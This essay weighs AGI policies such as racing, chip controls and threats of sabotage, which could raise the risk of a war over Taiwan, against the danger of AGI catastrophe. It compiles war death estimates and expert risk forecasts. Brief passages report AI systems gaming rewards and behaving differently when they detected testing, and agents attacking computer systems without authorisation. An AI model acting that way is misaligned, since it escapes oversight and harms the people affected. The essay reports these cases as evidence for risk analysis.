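# Risking War Deaths over Taiwan to Avert Uncertain AGI Dangers: The Decision Theory and the Ethics

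## How AGI policy could trade war risk now against danger later

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already come.

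Some of the AGI policies that governments and writers have proposed could make war more likely in the next few years, either over Taiwan or directly between nuclear powers. A state might rush to build AGI before its rival does, cut the rival off from computer chips, or threaten to attack anyone who builds AGI. Defenders of such policies say that they reduce the chance of a far larger disaster later. This AGI catastrophe could be human extinction, a permanent loss of control to AI, or the lasting domination of the world by one state or group. If they are right, the policies trade a higher risk of war now for a lower risk of catastrophe later, which raises the questions of whether the trade is worth making and whether anyone has the right to make it.

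Expected value is the usual tool for comparing the two dangers. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. A policy with a 2 percent chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 20, although no possible outcome has exactly 20 deaths. Expected value puts a fairly likely harm and a very unlikely but enormous one on the same scale, which makes it useful here but also causes much of the trouble. A policy's effect on the sum depends on how much it changes the probabilities. If the chance of an AGI catastrophe is 20 percent with or without chip controls, the controls add no safety.

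### What racing is

Racing means speeding up one's own AGI development, and slowing a rival's, to get there first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing, but describes what a person must believe for it to make sense. AGI must be feasible soon. Whoever controls it while others do not must gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take over the world. A nation's safety must depend heavily on who gets that advantage. And some rival must already be racing or be likely to start.

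Given these beliefs, two states face a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the payoffs. They think the states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best when both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. The difference matters because in a trust dilemma a state need not risk war to win, since it could try to convince its rival that neither of them is racing.

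### Why Taiwan matters

Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run large AI models, and factories in Taiwan, above all those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the best ones. Beijing claims the island, and in May 2026 President Xi Jinping warned President Trump that mishandling the Taiwan issue could lead to conflict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Sherry Hsiao describes how much American AI depends on Taiwan. Nvidia's next computing platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to manufacture its first in-house chip. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new American plants will make much difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage,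 because they are short of labour and water.

Her main claim is that the AI contest has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China's leaders wanted the island long before large language models existed, for reasons of national unity and Xi's legacy. They also seem to be planning to do without its chips. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would bar domestic firms from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced designs. A government that meant to seize the factories for their output would be unlikely to end its own industry's reliance on them first. This is a good argument against the common view that China would invade for chips, but it doesn't settle how the AI contest affects the risk of war. If the United States has more at stake, it may be readier to fight, which could deter an invasion or turn one into a larger war. And once Chinese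 firms stop buying from TSMC, China would lose less if a war destroyed the plants.

The AGI race may also affect the risk of war for reasons that have little to do with who owns the chip factories. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI strength is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so both sides might go to war thinking they would win. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to fight now. For these reasons, they think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. They are more doubtful that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, the attack might fail, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Yet they note that the United States risked nuclear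 war in the Cuban missile crisis.

None of this lets us quantify the danger, and specialists disagree even about whether a faster race to AGI would increase or reduce it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes both views. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the period before AGI, when neither government knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race might steady relations. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners. James Fearon argues that AGI will not let any state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender has decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker can never rehearse the strike. But leaders may not believe this. As Karl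 Mueller observes in the same volume, they act on what they expect of the technology, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war.

### Accepting war risk in order to win

In one form of the trade, a state accepts a higher risk of war by racing to build AGI or denying its rival chips, to avert the rival's permanent dominance or an AGI that a less careful developer fails to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for it in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a two-month lead over China would leave the United States no margin and make it rush through the most dangerous stage of development, while a two-year lead would let it use part of that time, for example six months, to pause and work on safety. Under his plan, once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer Beijing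 non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. He does not think a treaty would work before then, because a few months of secret work could give a country that cheated the decisive advantage, and everyone would know it.

He acknowledges the danger of war and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, as each side tries to disable the other's computing clusters before it falls behind for good. When he wrote, forecasts for both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan pointed to about 2027. He compares Taiwan's position to what Berlin's would have been in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had lain under it, and he sees a real chance that the last stage of the contest will take place during a world war. He does not estimate how much of this danger the American effort would itself add, so readers cannot weigh that added danger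 against the benefits of the lead.

A more recent and milder version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The company, which develops the Claude models, wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It proposes closing the gaps in export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and stopping Chinese laboratories from harvesting the outputs of American models to copy them. Chhabra (2025) had already told the US Senate, on the company's behalf, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would let an authoritarian government repress people without human enforcers, and that a close race would push firms on both sides to skimp on safety.

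In Anthropic's favourable scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression and so makes war less likely. Anthropic does not consider that Beijing might act before the gap became too wide to close. Bauschard (2026) raises this problem in *The Race to What?*, asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how China would react if the United States got the advantage he wants. China's reaction matters because the lead could invite an attack while America is still acquiring it, even if it could deter one afterwards.

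Amodei no longer argues simply for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to accelerate its own development and because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He still wants America to keep its lead. Developing AI quickly and preserving the American lead can therefore be separate policies, and they may carry different risks of war. Slower American progress would give Beijing less cause for panic, while tighter chip controls might give it more.

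### Threatening force so that nobody builds it

In the other form of the trade, states threaten force to stop anyone from building AGI. They would agree on a ban, or simply declare one, and back it with threats of cyberattack, sabotage or, in some proposals, the bombing of data centres. People drawn to this view fear that any developer would lose control of a superintelligence, so they would not feel safer if their own side built it first.

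A state racing to build AGI hopes that nobody will attack it, while a state enforcing a ban has to convince others that it would attack them if they broke it. If the target has nuclear weapons, the enforcing state must be ready to start the war it hopes to avoid. That war would be preventive, meaning that it is started to stop a threat that may arise later, rather than pre-emptive, which means that it responds to an imminent attack.

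Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a narrower, better-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and want to turn that expectation into a stable form of deterrence. Their threat aims only to stop one state from winning, not to enforce a ban. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. If they are right, a threat made early adds little to the risk of war but also does little to prevent AGI. Katzke and Futerman add that a state with cyber or conventional options may be more willing to strike, since it can hope, perhaps wrongly, that a limited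 attack will not bring nuclear retaliation.

### Why some call it a bad bargain

A third view is that risking war now by racing to build AGI gains nothing. Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China will see an American effort as a threat to its survival, and may attack the data centres or chip plants before the project is finished. The United States could escape this only if China failed to grasp the stakes, which contradicts the premise; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale; or if China thought it could win, which implies a close race that America might lose. Winning would also be dangerous, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could destroy the state that built it if control failed.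 Even if control held, the few people in charge would have more power than a liberal democracy could probably survive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by listing several catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by an AGI with the wrong goals, the use of an obedient AGI to dominate the world, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual shift of power from people to machines. They count a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. The risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others, and racing leaves less time to guard against any of them. Rendall and colleagues reduce the list to losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They also doubt that China is currently trying to win a race to superintelligence. If it isn't, American racing could provoke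 China to compete.

If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, racing to build AGI raises both the risk of war and the risk of an AGI catastrophe, so there is no trade between the two. Their case against racing is weakest when a rival is certain to race whatever anyone else does. They allow that racing may then be warranted, but they find such certainty implausible and think a state can influence what its opponent does.

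Much therefore depends on whether governments could verify that a rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. If nobody can verify restraint, Aschenbrenner's worry in Situational Awareness about secret cheating is a serious one, and the realistic alternative to an American lead may be a Chinese one.

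### The four quantities

A verdict on any of these policies needs four quantities:

1. how much the policy changes the chance of war;
2. how many people the war would kill;
3. how much the policy changes the chance of an AGI catastrophe;
4. what that catastrophe would cost.

The policy's expected harm is the first quantity multiplied by the second, and its expected benefit is the third multiplied by the fourth.

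The deaths in a war are probably the easiest of the four to estimate, though the range is wide. The two changes in risk are much harder. Each is a difference between two futures, only one of which will happen, so later events can't fully confirm an estimate. Each also depends on what the policy is compared with. Chip controls may look good compared with an unopposed Chinese victory but poor compared with a verified agreement between the two countries.

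How bad a catastrophe would be is partly an ethical question. Extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and prevent all future generations from existing. Philosophers dispute how much weight those generations should get. Lasting domination by one state might kill rather few people and still be a terrible loss, most of which would not show up in a count of deaths.

Few authors compare the risk of war now with the danger from AGI later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly ask whether racing serves a nation's own interest, and point out that the moral case for it also requires that one side's victory be much better for the world. Anthropic argues for the lead without estimating the expected harm of a war. Hardly anyone asks what the US or Chinese government owes the people of Taiwan when it raises their risk of death for the sake of everyone's future. Much of the argument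 therefore has to come from general decision theory and ethics, and from authors who mostly wrote about other cases.

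## How many people a war over Taiwan might kill

A war over Taiwan could mean a few weeks of clashes at sea, an invasion lasting months, or a nuclear exchange. The death toll would depend mostly on which of these happened. Researchers have estimated deaths for all three, though some of the figures are assumptions and others come from war games.

### A failed invasion

*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives one widely reported set of figures. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, published the study in January 2026. In the study's "major war" scenario, China fires missiles at Taiwan's forces and at US forces in Japan and Guam, then lands troops on Taiwan. Taiwanese and American strikes on ships and aircraft crossing the strait cut off the troops' supplies. After several months of heavy fighting, the Chinese withdraw, keeping only the small islands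 of Kinmen and Matsu.

| | Military | Civilian | Wording in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100,000 | none given | "losing" personnel |
| Taiwan | 50,000 | 50,000 | "casualties" |
| United States | 5,000 | 1,000 | "loses" |
| Japan | 1,000 | 500 | "loses" |
| Total | 156,000 | 51,500 | 207,500 altogether |

The study assumes these figures rather than estimating them. Bonnie Glaser, who edited it, explains that all the authors received the same scenarios so that readers could compare their chapters on China's economy, armed forces, social stability and foreign relations. She adds that the scenarios do not assert how a war would go, and she gives no calculation behind the 100,000. But the Taipei Times wrote that the study was "estimating" Chinese losses, and Focus Taiwan (2026) wrote that it sought to predict them.

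The reports also differed on whether the 100,000 were all deaths. Focus Taiwan called them fatalities, while Su and Hiciano's *100,000 Chinese Casualties if Beijing Attacked Taiwan, Says US Think Tank* called them casualties, a word that normally includes the wounded and often the captured and missing. The study itself is inconsistent in its wording. Two of its authors, Joel Wuthnow and Zack Cooper, write that the 100,000 were killed, and Wuthnow adds several hundred thousand more who were wounded, captured or missing. Taiwan's figures are casualties throughout.

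The total of 207,500 therefore probably mixes deaths with injuries. If everyone China, the United States and Japan "lose" dies, along with a third of Taiwan's casualties, the war kills about 141,000 people. It kills 207,500 only if all of Taiwan's casualties die. The worked example in the fourth section assumes 200,000 deaths, which is close to the higher figure.

Even 207,500 might be too low, because the scenario covers only an invasion that fails and stops. It doesn't count deaths from a successful conquest, from killings that might occur under occupation, or from a second attempt. Yet according to the study, as quoted in the Taipei Times, a humiliated Beijing would be "strongly tempted to relaunch the war".

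### The 2023 wargame

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, based its figures on a wargame of an invasion of Taiwan, which it ran 24 times and published in January 2023. The full text, reposted on the website Republic of Agora (2023), explains the method. Fixed rules, some based on weapons performance data, decided the result of each battle so that umpires' opinions could not affect it. The team ran a base scenario three times, using the assumptions it thought most likely, and used the other runs to see what happened when the assumptions changed.

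CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports that China lost in most runs of its wargame, but that the United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of military personnel, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. About 3,200 Americans died in the base case. International Policy Digest's *This Wargame Shows there are No Winners in a War Over Taiwan* gives an average of 6,960, but that counts all American casualties, not only deaths. For China, Responsible Statecraft (2023) quotes about 7,000 casualties on land, with a third assumed killed, and 15,000 soldiers lost at sea, with half assumed killed, or roughly 10,000 dead in total.

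The wargame and the German Marshall Fund's scenario are fairly close on American military deaths, at 3,200 and 5,000, but differ about tenfold on Chinese military deaths. The length of the war probably explains much of the Chinese difference, since Chinese troops in the scenario fight on the island for months. The wargame's figures are better founded because readers can inspect and change its rules, but they also depend on an assumption about the share of casualties who die.

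The game's designers also lacked classified information about weapons, as Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China’s battle for Taiwan would be* points out, and could say little about fighting in space and cyberspace. The largest omission was nuclear war. Becca Wasser, who took part in the game, told Insinna and Katz (2022), in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, that the players did not have to consider whether their conventional attacks might lead to a nuclear one. She thought this was sensible because the game had to be kept manageable, but it means the CSIS death toll applies only to a war that stays conventional.

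### Blockades

A blockade could kill far fewer people. Greitens and colleagues also consider a "minor conflict" in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports after a series of deadly clashes. American warships escort merchant vessels through, and both sides back down after several weeks. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die, but no foreigners do. Wuthnow describes an intermediate case in which China combines a full blockade with missile strikes on military sites. Taiwan loses hundreds of personnel, half a dozen Chinese ferries disappear on their way to port, and Beijing gives up.

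Specialists think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023 for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs and found that they all held this view. A policy that made some conflict over Taiwan more likely might therefore mostly raise the chance of a war that kills dozens or hundreds of people. But the review also found that most writers saw a considerable risk that a blockade would escalate.

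### Nuclear escalation

CSIS later worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to add nuclear weapons to its wargame. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports 15 runs of the new version, which is set in 2028. The 85 players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, think tanks and universities.

In seven runs, the China team used nuclear weapons, typically 12 to 30, to try to rescue a failing invasion. The outcome depended on the US response. Two US teams withdrew and let China keep part of the island. One struck Chinese forces on Taiwan with fewer than ten nuclear weapons, and the war ended with the invaders destroyed and Taiwan's status unchanged. Another attacked China's nuclear forces and also conceded part of the island. The other three struck Chinese cities, or military and economic targets inside them, and each run ended in an exchange that killed hundreds of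 millions of people.

In an eighth case, an American team wrongly believed it was losing and fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces. Cancian estimates 10 million or more prompt deaths in China, and several times that number later from radiation and other causes. China's retaliation caused several million civilian casualties in the United States.

The pressure to use nuclear weapons came mainly from defeat in the conventional war. China teams feared that a failed invasion could end Communist Party rule, which seemed worse to them than any likely American response to nuclear use. Nuclear war was therefore most likely to start in the outcome that the conventional studies count as a successful defence of Taiwan. Cancian mainly advises preparing terms that would let Beijing withdraw without humiliation. If leaders on either side believed that the outcome in Taiwan would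 decide who controlled AGI, they might be less willing to offer or accept such terms.

Cancian warns against treating the results as probabilities, so three catastrophic exchanges in 15 runs do not imply a 20 percent chance. The players acted as military commanders and judged nuclear weapons by their military usefulness. The organisers stood in for the national leaders and approved every request to use the weapons, because they wanted to study as many nuclear wars as possible. Real leaders would probably refuse some. Nuclear powers have fought many conventional wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and several of the China specialists who played thought that Beijing would find it abhorrent to use them on people it regards as compatriots. But a leader might also use them to shock an enemy into surrender when a commander would not have asked to.

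Even a small chance of escalation can dominate the expected death toll. Suppose that a conventional war kills 200,000 people and that a full exchange kills 200 million, which is the low end of "hundreds of millions". If *q* is the chance that the war becomes a full exchange, the expected number of deaths is

(1 − *q*) × 200,000 + *q* × 200,000,000.

The table gives the result for several values of *q*, and also for a smaller nuclear war that kills 10 million.

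| Chance that the war turns nuclear | Expected deaths if nuclear war kills 10 million | Expected deaths if nuclear war kills 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 210,000 | 400,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 2.2 million |
| 5% | 690,000 | 10.2 million |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 20.2 million |

A one in a thousand chance of a full nuclear exchange doubles the expected death toll. A one in a hundred chance multiplies it by eleven, even though 99 of every 100 such wars would still kill 200,000 people. Two people who agree about the conventional war could therefore disagree almost tenfold about the expected death toll, because one thinks escalation has a 1 percent chance and the other a 10 percent chance. They couldn't settle the disagreement by looking at past wars, because there is no record of nuclear powers fighting over stakes like these. Much of the expected harm on the war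 side thus comes from a small probability, which nobody can measure, of an enormous loss, although people usually regard the AGI side of the trade as the speculative one.

A nuclear war could also kill far fewer than hundreds of millions of people. *Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia* (2023), from RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, models a war over Taiwan in which China strikes first, the United States responds, and the two sides detonate 24 weapons in total. The weapons range from 8 to 300 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. The researchers counted deaths from heat, blast, fire and radiation within about a year, and later deaths from cancer. This is one of their more extensive scenarios, which produced millions of deaths and hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths. They ended each scenario before an all-out exchange of intercontinental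 missiles, but accepted that it could easily have led to one.

None of these counts includes famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and damage harvests around the world. IPPNW's *Nuclear Famine 2022* (2022), from a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, concludes that a war using less than a twentieth of the world's arsenal could kill hundreds of millions of people this way, "perhaps even billions". This depends on bombs falling on cities, and strikes on a fleet at sea would produce much less soot. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, agrees that after attacks on several cities the climate effects might kill more people than blast and radiation, but he regards both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain and denies that it threatens humanity's existence. If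 he is right, even the worst war over Taiwan would leave survivors and later generations, unlike an AGI catastrophe that caused extinction.

### Economic loss and indirect deaths

The economic damage would be great even if few people died in the fighting. In the German Marshall Fund study, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest cite an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a limited conflict would cost at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion, on what they call highly conservative assumptions. Bloomberg's analysts put the cost of a war at around $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's annual output.

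Wright and Vest expect the cost to rise unevenly as a crisis worsens. Investors tend to discount the chance of a full-scale war because it would be ruinous, so markets might stay fairly calm until war looked inevitable and then fall abruptly. Companies might then move their factories out of China for good.

Wright and Vest do not convert these losses into deaths, which would be hard to do. Taiwan depends on imported food and fuel, so a long blockade could kill people through hunger, failing hospitals and a lack of medicine. China is also a large net importer of food and energy, and exports support about 13 percent of its jobs. A deep recession would probably raise death rates in poor countries, where many families have no savings and governments have little money to help them. A blockade that killed a few dozen sailors could quite possibly kill many more people far from Taiwan. Until someone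 estimates these deaths, every total for a conventional war will probably be too low, perhaps by a lot.

### How likely a war is

Much of the speculation about when China might invade centres on 2027, by which time Xi Jinping has reportedly told the Chinese armed forces to be ready. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026), who grew up in Fujian when people there did expect war, argued in October that this countdown is illusory. Taiwan was not among the main subjects of the September summit between Xi and Trump. In Fujian, the Chinese province facing the island, the government is paying for railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen, which would be an odd investment for a state that expected to fight there soon. The argument is reasonable, though Liu accepts that the building boom doesn't rule out a conflict, and a government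 that builds for the long term can still blunder into a crisis.

The record of past warnings, several of which von Sydow lists, also favours the sceptics. In 2021 Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, thought an invasion could come within two years, and he said the same in 2023. Admiral Mike Gilday thought it might happen as early as 2022 or 2023, and General Mike Minihan had a "gut" feeling that America would be at war with China in 2025. All those dates have passed. In 2022 the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro forecast a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years, a period that ends in 2027.

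Experts were less alarmed when surveyed, but the surveys are now several years old. In 2022, CSIS asked 64 China specialists about the following decade. Just over half thought China was likely or very likely to use force short of an invasion, and 8 percent thought it was likely or very likely to invade. In a 2023 survey of more than 350 international relations scholars, the median estimate of the chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year was between 10 and 19 percent.

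Von Sydow does not think such forecasts are very reliable. Forecasters seldom start from how often comparable disputes have led to war, and no published study has used a statistical model to estimate the chance of this one. Taken together, however, the forecasts support the modest conclusion that most experts thought China was increasingly able to start a war but did not agree that it meant to. The US Department of Defense took a similar view in 2022, judging that China would put off using force as long as it thought it could still negotiate unification.

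### How concrete the deaths are

People who object to risking a war for the sake of AI safety often call the war deaths concrete and the AGI danger speculative. They are right about the kind of harm, because the effects of missiles, shipwreck, hunger and radiation on people are well known. It is also fairly clear who would be exposed: Taiwan's 23 million inhabitants, Chinese soldiers and sailors, American crews, and families near the bases in Guam and Japan. Officials can identify the people they are putting at risk, which affects what they owe those people.

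Estimates of how many people a war over Taiwan might kill range from a few dozen in a blockade to hundreds of millions in a nuclear exchange. For a conventional invasion alone, estimates of Chinese deaths differ by a factor of ten.

The effect of an AI policy on the chance of war is even less clear, because nobody has measured it. Measuring it would be hard. The median answer in the 2023 survey fell in a band ten percentage points wide, so a similar survey might not detect a 3-point increase in risk, which is what the worked example assumes. The military balance, Taiwanese politics and American arms sales also affect the risk, and they are changing at the same time. According to Liu, Trump appears to treat a delayed $14 billion package of weapons for Taipei as something to bargain with. His decision about it could affect the risk more than any rule about computer chips.

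Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a larger American stake in Taiwan's factories could either deter an invasion or widen the war that followed one. Wuthnow's chapter gives some support to deterrence. He thinks Beijing holds back mainly because it expects the United States to intervene, and that its calculations would be "fundamentally different" if Taiwan looked isolated. If he is right, moving chip production to Arizona could make war more likely by giving Washington less reason to fight.

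## What the AGI dangers are and how far a policy could change them

Governments that accept a higher risk of war for the sake of AI safety may fear different disasters: that AI will escape human control, that a rival state will dominate the world for good, or that a small group will use AGI to seize power at home. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may want everyone to slow down, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory may want the United States to hurry.

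### How the dangers differ

AI that escaped human control could cause extinction, whereas domination by a state or a small group would probably leave most people alive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. They leave this difference out when they compare racing with restraint, which makes racing look better.

It is hard to compare deaths and lasting authoritarian rule on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale that treated such rule as equal to a million deaths. The researchers concede that 100 million deaths might be a closer match.

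A policy can also lower one danger while raising another. An AGI that reliably obeys its owners is less likely to escape control, but a would-be dictator needs that same obedience. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four strategies on the risks each would leave. These risks include misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship.

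| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| American national project to build AGI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Compared with light regulation, the American project makes war more likely and reduces only the risk of misuse. Threats of sabotage also make war more likely, but they reduce the risk of losing control as well, so this is the only one of the four strategies that accepts a higher risk of war in return for safety from AI itself. A halt involves no such trade-off, though Barnett and Scher admit it would be difficult to achieve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and the ratings are their own judgements. Someone who thought a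 careful American project could keep AGI under control would rate the second row differently.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best current estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years, which today would be more than 800 million deaths.

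The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for two futures. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The table also shows the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) answered nearly the same question.

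| Median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

A catastrophe of this size would not necessarily cause extinction. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, so both groups attributed most of the risk to catastrophes that at least 5,000 people would survive. Multiplying LEAP's 10 percent by 8 billion deaths would therefore overstate the deaths its panel predicted.

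Combining the two LEAP rows into a single forecast requires a probability for each future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. In 2025 it reported the result as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after critics pointed out the difference in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

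The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, broadly one from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12 percent chance.

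AI researchers gave answers between these extremes in 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others surveyed 2,778 of them. One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which is higher because some people gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a 2024 round, but the group had not published the results as of October 2025.

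The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. When the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the same question before the talks began, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. People who attend such events probably worry more about AI than most people do.

Estimates are also higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on a civilisational scale. The experts they polled in three rounds in late 2025 gave an average chance of 21.5 percent that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause such an outcome by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. But a loss of $100 billion could hardly justify risking a war over Taiwan, so this figure is a poor guide to the chance of an AGI catastrophe.

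None of these questions is specifically about the danger that a rival state will permanently dominate the world, which is what many supporters of racing fear most. The closest LEAP question is about democracies turning authoritarian. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will do so by 2040. This estimate is more relevant to seizures of power at home than to domination from abroad, and it doesn't measure permanent loss of democracy, because an authoritarian government can still fall.

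### How far to trust the estimates

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening so early at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. LEAP's experts expected the best AI system to score 33 percent on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

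These mistakes do not show that forecasters have also underestimated the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. People who did well on them were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly. But the mistakes are a reason to give more weight to LEAP's forecasts for rapid progress, which put the risk by 2100 five times higher than its forecasts for slow progress.

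Recent AI systems have also behaved in some of the ways safety researchers feared. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and others that could tell when someone was testing them and changed their behaviour. These cases are good evidence that training does not reliably give AI the goals its developers want, and that tests can miss the problem. They are much weaker evidence about how often an AI too capable for anyone to switch off would have dangerous goals.

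### From a policy to its effect

The chance of a catastrophe is only an upper limit on how much a policy could reduce that chance. The actual reduction depends on a chain of events, any of which may fail to happen.

Take a policy of speeding up American AGI development, and suppose that the chance of a catastrophe without it is 10 percent, which is LEAP's median for 2100 if progress is rapid. The other figures here are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

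1. There is a 20 percent chance that the policy gives the United States a large lead it would not otherwise have had.
2. There is a 40 percent chance that the lead lasts until AGI is close, even though rivals copy and steal.
3. There is a 25 percent chance that the United States spends the lead on safety.
4. The extra safety work halves the chance of catastrophe, from 10 percent to 5 percent, a fall of 5 percentage points.

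The policy's effect is the product of the four:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 5 points = 0.1 point.

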